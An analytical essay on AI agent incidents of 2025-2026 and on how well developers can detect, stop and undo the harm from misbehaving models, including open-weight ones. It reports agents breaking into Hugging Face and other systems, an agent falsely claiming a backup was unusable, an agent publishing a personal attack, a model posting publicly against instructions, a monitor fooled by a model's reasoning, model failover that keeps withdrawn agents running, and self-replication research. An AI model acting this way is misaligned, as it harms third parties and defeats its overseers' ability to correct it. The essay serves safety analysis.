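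That month Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was less fortunate with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Gupta asked it to move some files into a new folder. According to Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent did not check. It then tried to move each file into the missing folder, but on that computer the command instead renamed the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, leaving at most the last one.

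Moving a file is normally reversible, so a gate that relied on fixed labels would have let all these commands through. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss, and a recent backup would have repaired it. In Lemkin's case a backup existed, and the main obstacle was the agent's false claim that it could not be used. People cleaning up after an agent should therefore check for themselves what they can restore.

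### How the cases compare

| Case | Delay before the operator knew | What ended the activity | Repairs by others | What could not be restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nine days from the start of the attack | Many runs ended; Hugging Face removed remaining access | Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials; JFrog repaired its software | Secrecy of copied code and data |
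| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, seven for the fourth | Time limits, lost access, a used-up allowance, one model's own decision | PyPI removed the package; companies had to secure their systems | Privacy of users' data |
| AISI, July 2026 | Three days | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert | GitHub removed accounts and posts; a maintainer refused the code | Time and trust of the people targeted |
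| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | About two months | The agent had finished | Little, since the tip was marked as spam | Nothing significant known |
| Replit, July 2025 | Short; the user noticed | The deletion was complete | Lemkin restored the database | Nothing significant known |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Short; the user noticed | The agent had run out of files to move | None possible without a backup | All but the last file |

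Lemkin and Gupta noticed the two deletions quickly because they were in charge of the agents and the lost data was their own. In the security tests, the agents harmed strangers, who did not know that an agent was involved or whose it was. The operators saw tests that appeared to be running normally, so they could find the harm only by looking for it.

Stopping the agents was much quicker than noticing them. AISI needed an hour and OpenAI less than six hours to begin shutting down its runs. But OpenAI could have acted much earlier, since it had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff on call saw the evidence but did not recognise how serious it was. If OpenAI had suspended ExploitGym until it understood the message board, the agents would not have been running at the time of the attack.

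OpenAI has since changed the rule for such decisions. The most severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, which is the right response to the mistake of 27 June. The rule will also interrupt a lot of harmless research, and it will last only if managers accept those interruptions.

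All three organisations are adding live monitoring of agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. Both companies tested their monitors on attacks they already understood, so the results probably overstate how well the monitors would detect new ones. Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. This monitor is a language model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

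Ordinary customers have more protection than the targets of these tests did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards in its own tests and in AISI's. In Anthropic's replays, the filters it ships with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the harness and instructions its customers use. Both results come from the companies that sell the products, and they apply to hacking. The safeguards on Replit and Gemini CLI did not prevent either deletion, because deleting a database and moving files are everyday programming tasks.

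### Repairs by outsiders

The operators could shut down their own agents but could not repair other people's systems. Hugging Face had to replace its own credentials, and only PyPI and GitHub could take down what agents had published on their sites. Each of these organisations already had staff or software for dealing with human attackers, which also worked reasonably well against agents. PyPI removed the malicious package in about an hour without anyone at Anthropic knowing it was there.

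Luck also helped, because the package reached security companies' scanners, which expect malware, rather than the office computers of a firm that would have run it without suspicion. A small business with no security team might never have learned that an agent had been inside its systems, unless the operator told it.

Outsiders can also repair more if the operator tells them exactly what happened. Hugging Face had to work out from its own records which credentials the agents had touched, while OpenAI held logs of the agents' actions. Once the two companies compared records, each could check its findings. Anthropic could give its victims a similar account, but on 30 July, six days after finding the break-in, it was still trying to reach the third company.

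## Who can stop an agent that runs on open weights?

After the attacks of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each admitted that the agents were theirs, and each could stop its own runs. The victims of an agent that runs on open weights may have neither advantage. No developer can withdraw the model, so the victims depend on the agent's operator (the person or company running it) to stop it, or on other companies that may not know it exists. Stopping the agent also does not undo its effects.

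### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent using the name MJ Rathbun. In response, the agent attacked him personally in a post of about 1,100 words on its blog.

Nobody claimed the agent at first, so Shambaugh reconstructed its activity from public records on GitHub. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, he reports that it worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

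Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own work, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. By this account, the operator did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it, and responded to the complaints by telling the agent to "act more professional". On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it, and a 5% chance that a human had pretended to be an agent. The operator's account is impossible to check, but the agent's pace and long hours support the explanation that it acted on its own.

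The agent took its personality from a short text file, which included an instruction to have strong opinions and the line "Don't stand down." The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line had appeared.

It is unclear which model wrote the attack, and the AI Incident Database lists it as an "unknown large language model". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that people can install on their own machines, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did. Some or all of the models may have been closed, but no developer stopped the agent. A developer of open weights would have had even less information to act on.

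The operator finally ended the experiment. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and rented server, and quotes a notice on the agent's GitHub profile that it would "cease all activity indefinitely". The deletion probably also destroyed the best evidence of which model had written what. The operator could have deleted the machine at any time, although the agent had earlier argued on GitHub that an operator could do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

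Deleting the agent did not repair Shambaugh's reputation. Roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute had sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account online as a public record. He had also spent hours on the day of the attack drafting a blog post giving his side. He thinks the post worked, but he had the unusual advantages of already knowing how such agents behave and having time to answer.

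### Who would have come forward?

Hugging Face had a similar problem in July. It had already contained the break-in when it announced it, but said it did not know whether the agents ran on a closed model with broken safeguards or on an open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified the models as its own.

Hugging Face could close the entry point and replace its credentials without knowing which model was behind the attack, but knowing this would have helped it judge whether the attack might resume and who held the stolen data.

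OpenAI could come forward because it had run the agents and kept their logs, which mattered more than having trained the models. If a stranger had carried out the same attack using GLM-5.2 on rented machines, only the stranger would have known. Z.ai, which published the weights, would have had no logs to search. As Tse and colleagues explain, the developer of an open-weight model cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source.

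People who run agents on open weights may still report what those agents do. AISI reported what its agents had done even though other organisations had trained the models, and a careful company testing an open-weight model might do the same. A criminal would have no reason to, and someone who had left an agent running and forgotten about it would not know there was anything to report.

### Switching models within a harness

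Even if the victim identifies the model and every host agrees to withdraw it, the agent may carry on. The harness holds the agent's instructions, memory and passwords, and it can send them to a different model.

OpenClaw can switch models automatically. Its *Model failover* page explains that when a request fails, the harness first retries the same model if the problem looks temporary. It then tries any other accounts the operator has with the same company, and after that the next model on the operator's list. The switch can be triggered by a revoked key, an unpaid bill, or a reply that the model does not exist, which a harness might well receive after a model is withdrawn. The feature keeps an assistant working through an outage, but it responds the same way when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons.

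If the operator has chosen one particular model for a session, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of switching to another. Most refusals also end the attempt, so OpenClaw does not normally go down the list until it finds a model that will comply. However, when an OpenAI model refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, OpenClaw can in some cases send the request once to another OpenAI model.

Operators can also change models by hand. In April 2026, after Anthropic stopped covering outside harnesses in its subscriptions, one customer had to remove Claude Opus 4.6 from a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. rogs.me's *How I configured OpenClaw's multi model setup so you don't have to* (2026) describes how the customer replaced it, adding one of the new models by phone. The post's opening, reproduced on bubbles.town, credits the assistant, by then running on the open-weight model GLM-5, with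 writing over 95% of the text. This customer only wanted a calendar assistant back, but people who depend on an agent would probably also replace a model that was withdrawn for safety reasons.

Switching models can still help if the fault was in the old model's weights. The new model may not share it, in which case the operator will have corrected the agent unintentionally. But the new model will receive the same instructions, so a fault in those, as there may have been with MJ Rathbun, will carry over.

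### Who is left to intervene

At least five parties other than the developer might be able to stop an agent. The times below are rough estimates, counted from when a party has learned of the problem and decided to act.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Everything the harness records | The whole agent | Seconds or minutes |
| The host that runs the model | Text going into and out of the model, and the customer's account | The customer's access to that host | Minutes |
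| The cloud provider that rents out the machine | Payment details, processor use and network traffic, but usually not what the agent is doing | The machine | Minutes |
| A service the agent logs in to | The agent's actions on that service | Its account there, and sometimes its posts or payments | Minutes |
| Police and courts | Whatever they can legally demand from the others | Machines and accounts within their jurisdiction | Days to months |

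Deciding to stop an agent usually takes longer than stopping it. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped the agent in a minute but let it run for six more days. A cloud provider has to check whether a complaint is true before it cuts off a paying customer, and a stranger's complaint about an unidentified agent is easy to ignore.

An operator who runs gpt-oss-120b on a single processor at home needs neither a host nor a cloud provider. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, write that "no intermediaries can monitor" agents that people run locally. But such an agent still has to use other people's services to affect anyone else, so those services are often the most dependable place to stop it.

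A service can block an agent without knowing which model it uses or who operates it. MJ Rathbun submitted its code, posted its comments and published its blog through GitHub, so GitHub could have ended most of the agent's public activity by suspending one account. PyPI removed Claude's malicious package in July without knowing where it came from.

Relying on services to stop an agent is a weak safeguard because each service can see only its own part of the system. MuleRun's *Respect to the Man Chasing AI Immortality* describes how a company that hosts agents discovered that one person was using 887 accounts to keep a system of agents running. Suspending any one account would have made little difference. The company could reconstruct the whole system only because the person running it had left the passwords and records in an unprotected public database, and a more careful operator's system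 would have been much harder to understand and stop.

Police and courts can link an agent's activity across several companies because they can require each one to hand over records. For instance, an internet provider can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. But the customer's network address may change or be shared by many people, and a court can do little about a machine in a country that does not cooperate. The law is more likely to deter future operators than to stop a fast-moving agent.

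### Could an agent keep itself running?

So far, someone has always paid for the agent's machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* considers an agent that pays for its own computing with money it earns. Such an agent could keep running after its operator lost interest, and even a court that tracked down the operator might not be able to stop the agent.

Such an agent would need to obtain money and machines, copy its weights and harness onto them, and keep the copies running. In 2025, AISI tested many of these skills separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent machines from cloud companies, but they failed the kind of identity check that banks use. According to AISI, they also struggled to set up copies that would last. The models it tested are now far behind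 the best, and AISI warned that the ability to replicate could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

Doing each step of self-replication once is easier than doing them all in a row, so *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. The copy has to work, and the process has to persist and succeed in different computing environments.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether open-weight models could copy themselves to other machines. In a minority of attempts, the models broke into a practice machine and installed a working copy of themselves, and some copies then did the same to further machines. The copies needed no host or developer. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same families. But the researchers had told the models to replicate and had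 made the targets easy, giving each a single weakness to exploit and no further defences. Each target also had the powerful processors that the model needed, which most computers lack. The results show that models can replicate under favourable conditions, but are little evidence of whether they would try without instructions.

Air and colleagues point out that people would have to disable every copy of an agent that spreads. But they would not have to find them all at once. Suppose each copy makes an average of *r* new copies before somebody disables it. Starting from 1,000 copies, the tenth generation will contain 1,000 × *r*¹⁰, which is about one copy if *r* is 0.5 and about 2,600 if *r* is 1.1. Companies that repair their systems quickly and watch for unusual processor use could keep *r* below 1 without knowing where the agent came from. The calculation assumes that the agent does not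 get better at spreading or hiding. Even a few copies can also do serious harm before they disappear.

So far, it looks harder for an agent to cover its costs legally. Build Fast with AI's *AI news today September 8 2026* (2026) reports on a trial in which seven leading models received real bank accounts, inboxes and payment services. None earned anything, and running the models alone cost 135% of their starting money. One trial cannot rule out that a better-prepared agent would make a profit, and an agent that runs on stolen computing power has lower costs.

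The evaluations suggest that open-weight models can perform several of the necessary steps, but no evaluation has shown a model supporting itself for long in the real world without human help. A willing person can supply much of what is missing by opening a bank account and paying for a server. For now, an agent whose operator is hiding, careless or determined to keep it running is a more likely problem than one that runs without human help.

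### Agent identifiers and shared ways to undo actions

Chan and colleagues propose building tools around agents that would make it easier to find such operators and reverse their agents' actions. They compare this to road safety, which depends on number plates and traffic lights as well as driver training.

An agent identifier would be a unique code for one running agent, protected by cryptography against forgery. If the agent created helpers for parts of a task, the code could link them to it. Services that had trouble with the same agent could also use the code to recognise that it was the same one. Identity binding, a separate step, would connect the agent to a legally responsible person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep that name private and reveal it only under agreed conditions, such as a criminal investigation.

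MJ Rathbun's operator might well have accepted such a system if GitHub had required it. Shambaugh could then have asked the intermediary on the first day to contact the operator. The Shamblog calls for rules of this kind, including legal liability for operators and a duty on platforms to enforce the rules.

Operators who do not want to take part are a harder problem. A service could refuse any agent without an identifier, but the agent could then pretend to be a person. Tests meant to tell people from software are already unreliable, and ordinary programs, which also use these services, have no identifiers. A service could demand proof of identity from everyone, but people would then lose their anonymity, which protects whistleblowers, among others.

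Chan and colleagues suggest giving operators incentives as well as requirements. A service could open a separate channel for agents, with simpler pages and higher usage limits. If something went wrong, it could close that channel and leave the human one open. The agent channel would appeal to most businesses, but not to someone planning an attack. Chan and colleagues also think the opportunity may be brief, because agents will need a special channel less once they can use ordinary websites well.

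An identifier could also create misplaced trust. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the certificate. Something similar could happen with agents if certifiers did not check them properly.

Shared ways to undo an agent's actions depend less on its operator. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment and a social network can remove a post whether or not the agent has an identifier. Chan and colleagues want more services to offer such reversals, with standard ways to request them, and note that these tools are useful even if few organisations adopt them. For example, a messaging service for agents could take back a message that was hijacking every agent that read it.

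Some businesses would resist, because a shop cannot plan its stock if customers' agents can cancel orders at any time. Governments could require them to cooperate, as US law already does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. Easy reversals might also make operators careless, since others would bear much of the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance, with operators paying a premium and part of each loss. But an operator who refuses to be identified is unlikely to buy insurance, so the bank, the shop or the victim would still pay for that agent's mistakes.

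## How far can the corrections of 2023 to 2026 be extrapolated?

In most of the known corrections since 2023, the company that decided to act also ran the faulty model. That gave it much more control than a bank needs to reverse an agent's payment, which the bank can do without knowing which model the agent ran on. These corrections are good evidence about future failures only if most of those failures also involve a model run by the company that decides to act.

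### Sorting the cases

Whether a correction works depends largely on who can switch off the copies of the model and whether the harm ends when the model stops. The table sorts the main cases by these two factors.

| Who can switch off the copies | Harm largely ended with the model | Harm remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and its partners | Bing (2023), Gemini's images (2024), GPT-4o and Grok (2025) | Replit and Gemini CLI (2025); security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI (2026) |
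| A customer with its own isolated copy | None known | None known |
| Whoever holds a copy (open weights) | Gemma's false allegation (2025) | Possibly MJ Rathbun (2026) |

The four clear successes are in the top left. In the top right, the number of successes depends on what counts as a correction. If a correction requires the operator to notice the agent and stop it before it finishes, Anthropic's cases were failures, because no person stopped any of those agents. Carlsmith asks only whether people kept the system from gaining or holding on to power. By that standard, most of the cases were successes, since the agents did not keep the access they had gained.

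The other two rows are nearly empty. Nobody has reported a serious fault in the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's isolated networks, but outsiders would probably not hear of one. Several withdrawals of open-weight models had little to do with misbehaviour: Microsoft had missed a test of WizardLM-2, and Meta was reacting to a leak of LLaMA. Gemma's withdrawal comes closest to a real correction, but Google removed the model from only one website and left the weights in circulation. MJ Rathbun may not have used an open-weight model.

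Carlsmith's hard example, a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, would belong in the bottom right of the table. That part may be empty because such failures are rare, or because nobody can tell which model was responsible. The attack on Hugging Face is in the top row only because OpenAI came forward.

### Ten successes in ten cases

Suppose that developers had faced ten failures of the top-left kind and corrected all ten. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a forecast. It assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the chance of success in the next case is

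(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After ten successes in ten cases, the rule gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next case will succeed. The probability is below 100% because ten cases could all go well by luck. The rule assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the first ten.

Now suppose that only 40% of future failures are of that kind, and that people correct an unknown share *q* of the others. The overall rate of correction is then

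0.4 × 11/12 + 0.6 × *q*.

The overall correction rate could be anywhere from 37%, if people correct none of the unfamiliar failures, to 97%, if they correct all of them. The ten successes cannot show where in this range the true rate lies.

More successes of the same kind would hardly narrow the range. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 cases, it would still run from 40% to almost 100%, because 60% of future failures are of a kind that nobody has observed. Even a few unfamiliar cases would be more useful. If people had corrected one out of two, Laplace's rule would put *q* at 50% and the overall rate at 67%, though two cases are very weak evidence. The rule also gives 50% with no cases, but that figure comes entirely from the starting assumption.

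An average rate of correction is also the wrong measure for the fifth premise, since one sufficiently large uncorrected failure might be enough. Even if all future failures were of the familiar kind, the chance that developers would correct the next ten in a row is

11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21,

or about 52%. This is far from a 48% chance of disaster, because most uncorrected failures would be minor. But a high success rate in each case can leave a considerable chance of at least one exception.

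Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this exercise. They argue that a meaningful probability needs either a set of similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. If they are right, Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise has little foundation, but nobody can lower it by counting past corrections either, because those would not be similar enough to the events he is estimating.

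### Harm that remains after a correction

Counting successes also treats a correction that came after an hour the same as one that came after three months. A simple sum accounts for the difference:

remaining harm = (harm per day × days until the stop) − harm repaired + harm from copies the stop does not reach.

The invented figures below compare three faults that each do 100 units of harm a day. The developer of the closed chatbot replaces it after five days, about as long as OpenAI took with GPT-4o. The agent runs for nine days, and people later repair a third of the damage. The open-weight chatbot has the same fault as the closed one. Its developer also acts after five days, but can reach only the 40% of use that goes through its own service and cooperative hosts.

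| | Before the stop | Repaired | From copies not reached | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chatbot | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Agent on a closed model | 900 | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| Open-weight chatbot | 500 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,500 |

For the closed chatbot, the amount of harm depends almost entirely on how quickly somebody notices the problem. OpenAI's rollback took about one of the five days, so even an instant rollback would have left 400 units of harm.

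The figure for the open-weight chatbot comes from the remaining 60% of its use, which does 60 units of harm a day, or 1,800 in the first month. If holders then replace 30% of the remaining copies each month, the monthly harm falls to 1,260, then 882, and the total approaches 1,800 / 0.3 = 6,000. If more hosts cooperated and the stop reached 80% of use instead of 40%, the total would fall to 2,000. But if some holders never updated, the total would keep growing for as long as they used the model.

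The agent's figure is probably too low because it is based on a steady rate of harm. An agent can use each password it finds to reach more systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face users' credentials they had found online to gain administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines within about three days. If an agent did 100 units of harm on the first day and the daily harm then doubled each day, stopping it after two days would limit the total to 300 units, compared with 51,100 after nine days.

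Stopping a model may also leave copies of what it produced in circulation. OpenAI describes a harmless example in its July 2026 post on long-running models. A model that OpenAI was using internally took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, and the model made one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI controlled every copy of its model but could not withdraw the method. This method was useful, but malicious code could spread in the same way.

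### Failures that nobody noticed

People can correct a failure only after they notice it, so the share of all failures they correct is the share they notice multiplied by the share of noticed failures they correct. The known cases are mainly evidence about the second share. If developers noticed only half of all failures and fixed 95% of those, they would correct about 48% of the total, but the public record would still show mostly successes.

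There is good evidence that some failures go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found its four break-ins of early 2026 only because it searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed one. A list of known failures drawn up on 1 July 2026 would have left out all four. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour missed at the time.

Public collections have a further bias. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it depends on what journalists find interesting. A chatbot that praises Hitler makes headlines, but one that gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients probably doesn't. They also compare cars with social media. People can usually trace a crash caused by a faulty car to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media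 causes, and companies have had less reason to fix their products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The recorded corrections come mostly from the uses that resemble cars.

Many successful corrections are also missing from the record. Companies test models constantly and have little reason to announce each fault they fix before release. Including these fixes would raise the count of corrections, perhaps by a lot, but nearly all of them would involve faults that tests can detect, which are already the best documented.

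Correction also changes which faults remain. Carlsmith argues that developers will rarely release an obviously misaligned system, since it would not be useful. They will release systems that did well in testing, including any that did well only because the tests missed a fault. Even an honest model can have such faults, and the problem is worse if a model hides them.

Suppose users have a 20% chance each day of noticing a fault, so they take five days on average to notice it. If the model conceals 99 out of 100 signs of the fault, the daily chance might fall to 0.2% and the average delay rise to 500 days. At 100 units of harm a day, the average harm before users notice it would rise from 500 units to 50,000, even if the rollback worked as well as before.

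Developers hope to learn about concealment from early, clumsy attempts. Carlsmith considers this plausible but warns in a footnote that the clumsy period could be very short or might not happen at all. A system needs some understanding of its situation to see that power would help it, and with much the same understanding it would see that getting caught would be bad for it. But people's ability to detect bad behaviour can also improve, as Carlsmith acknowledges. The outcome depends on whether that ability improves faster than the systems' understanding. The past corrections are little help in judging this, because GPT-4o, Bing and Grok did not try to hide what was wrong with them.

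### The case for learning from corrections

OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety explains why the company relies on learning from released models. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work a person can, to arrive in one leap. On that view, people could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, so OpenAI at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If so, people can encounter each new fault while the stakes are still fairly low, and release "aids rather than opposes safety".

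The internal trial of 2026 is OpenAI's best example of a correction. After pausing the model, the company replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. One of these was a command that would have halted every program the model was allowed to halt on its machine, but it timed out before running. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

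OpenAI published this post on 20 July. On the same day, according to its technical report, it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face more than a week earlier. Those agents were in a security test without the company's usual safeguards, so the attack does not contradict the post. But if a company may take nine days to notice a serious problem, it can infer little from not having seen one.

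Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the 2025 statement for where it puts the burden of proof. He thinks it tilts the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would be a poor rule for faults that people can discover only after release. The statement is more cautious in places. OpenAI says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says it may test dangerous models in secure settings or give them only to trusted users, which would let it learn by correction without giving every model to the public.

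*Putting up Bumpers*, a plan on Anthropic's alignment science blog, goes further and prepares to correct a model if alignment fails. It compares its safeguards to the bumpers in a bowling lane, which keep a child's badly aimed ball out of the gutter as long as they hold.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on any developer's plan than on organisations' habit of trying systems on minor tasks first. They accept that a deceptive system might pass these trials, but they regard deception as an engineering problem on which defenders have several advantages. Defenders can examine the model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add protections outside the model.

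They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question.

This is a stronger argument than counting past successes, because it offers a reason for those successes that might continue to hold. It works best for power that organisations hand over. OpenAI's agents took administrator access at Hugging Face, where nobody had granted it to them after watching them do smaller jobs. Safety then depended on Hugging Face's own defences, which detected the intruders. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its response and had stopped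 the intruders within two days of noticing them. However, METR could not determine why the agents' activity had died down.

### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this kind of learning will fail when it matters most. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which blows up the ladder and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top. A climber who had survived ten rungs could use Laplace's rule to estimate an 11/12 chance of surviving the next, but would get the same estimate if the next rung were the top one.

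A comment quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the same gap. People can observe and learn from most failures, but with some, "failure kills the observer". Even if progress towards that point is gradual, people still have to apply lessons from survivable failures to fatal ones.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; "ASI" is artificial superintelligence) illustrates the difficulty with cases from engineering and war. In 1982, six years after the Viking 1 probe landed on Mars, engineers sent it a software update to look after its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could no longer receive signals, including any correction. Rolling back a model likewise depends on systems that a fault might damage. In July 2026, after OpenAI had received an alert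 and before it began shutting down the runs, its agents created a new administrator account on one of the systems the company was trying to secure.

In two other cases, relevant experience was not enough. NASA had flown earlier probes and tested Mars Observer, but lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked slowly into the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, which tests on Earth had not reproduced. France used lessons from the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts. Its generals expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German attack long enough for them to bring up troops. The Germans got through faster than expected, and France had no chance to correct the mistake.

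Yudkowsky argues that safe tests will differ from the real case of superintelligence, because a system too weak to defeat humanity has good reason to behave, while one that could win may not. Lending someone ten dollars is likewise a poor test of whether they would steal a billion, since they can work out which theft is worth the risk.

These examples make the danger easy to understand, but they too are a selection, since each is a failure. Having only one attempt makes failure permanent but does not by itself make it likely. Engineers have repaired distant probes by radio, and Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, cites the moon landing as a complex project that worked the first time, after practice in less dangerous conditions. In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader observes that Germany also had only one chance to get its attack right, and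 succeeded.

Much of that discussion concerns whether Yudkowsky's critics have misread him. Christiano and others answer that people can learn from earlier failures. Yudkowsky agrees, but they disagree about whether people can learn enough. Another reader objects that the essay gives no way to work out how much of what they learn would carry over. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to OpenAI's posts. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave several questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned system would win.

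Carlsmith's later essay distinguishes between takeover by one agent acting alone, by a group of agents working together, and by many agents that each seek power without coordinating. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent a single agent from taking over by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Uncoordinated failures matter because the fifth premise, as worded in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), concerns power-seeking that scales "in aggregate", so no single system has to defeat everyone.

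The time between such failures then makes a large difference. People may have recovered from one agent's escape if the next comes six months later, but they may have to deal with both at once if the escapes are only a few days apart. The average number of open cases equals the number of new cases per day multiplied by the days each takes to resolve. OpenAI needed ten days from its alert to account for all the models involved. If each case took that long, one every 180 days would mean an average of 0.06 open at a time, while one a day would mean ten, all competing for the attention of the same investigators and staff at sites such as GitHub. Each case would then take longer to resolve, and the number open would rise further.

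A third reader sees all this as a problem of control, which people lose when a system goes off course faster than they can correct it. This view fits both sides of the dispute better than a count of attempts does. OpenAI is betting that correction will keep up, while Yudkowsky expects the system to outpace or disable it.

### Patches, laws, defences and better models

The best reply to the doubts about rollback is that it is one of several forms of correction. People also patch software, pass laws, strengthen their defences and move to better models, so anyone who looks only at whether a developer can recall the weights will underestimate how much people can do.

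Better models can displace a faulty one without a recall, as newer models displaced Meta's Llama on OpenRouter in 2025. In the sum above, this reduces the harm from copies the developer cannot reach. Displacement helps less if the newer models share the fault, or if people keep the old one inside products they rarely update.

Laws can shorten the delay before a model is stopped. US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, citing the attack on Hugging Face. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But developers would have to report only certain serious events that happened outside structured testing, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. The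 attack on Hugging Face came out of a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. A shutdown order also could not stop copies of a published model on other people's machines.

Defences are the most promising part of the reply because they do not depend on who holds the weights. PyPI would have removed Claude's malicious package even if an open-weight model had made it. Cases like this are therefore better evidence about the nearly empty rows of the table than any rollback is, but there are only a few of them, and luck helped in several.

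Narayanan and Kapoor call the broader strategy resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they urge institutions to react quickly to effects that nobody can foresee instead of trying to prevent all harm. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life. On this view, the important measure is AI's benefit minus the damage it causes.

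That is a sensible way to think about incidents like those of July 2026, where the harm was limited and the victims recovered. It is less helpful for a disaster from which nobody can recover. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a disaster unlikely, but they acknowledge that publishing more open models may make society more resilient if AI is an ordinary technology, and may make a superintelligent system harder to control if AI is not ordinary. They recommend moving cautiously and being ready to change course, although weights that are already public limit how far anyone could do so.

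The reply therefore refutes the view that people are helpless without rollback. But it relies on other forms of correction, which each need their own evidence and so far have short track records. OpenAI's return to the older GPT-4o shows that a company can replace its own model, but it doesn't show that a hospital could keep out an agent that nobody can switch off.

### What this means for Carlsmith's fifth premise

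Weakening an argument against a claim is different from supporting the claim. If a witness who gave a suspect an alibi turns out to have been asleep at the time, the suspect loses the alibi, but that isn't evidence of guilt.

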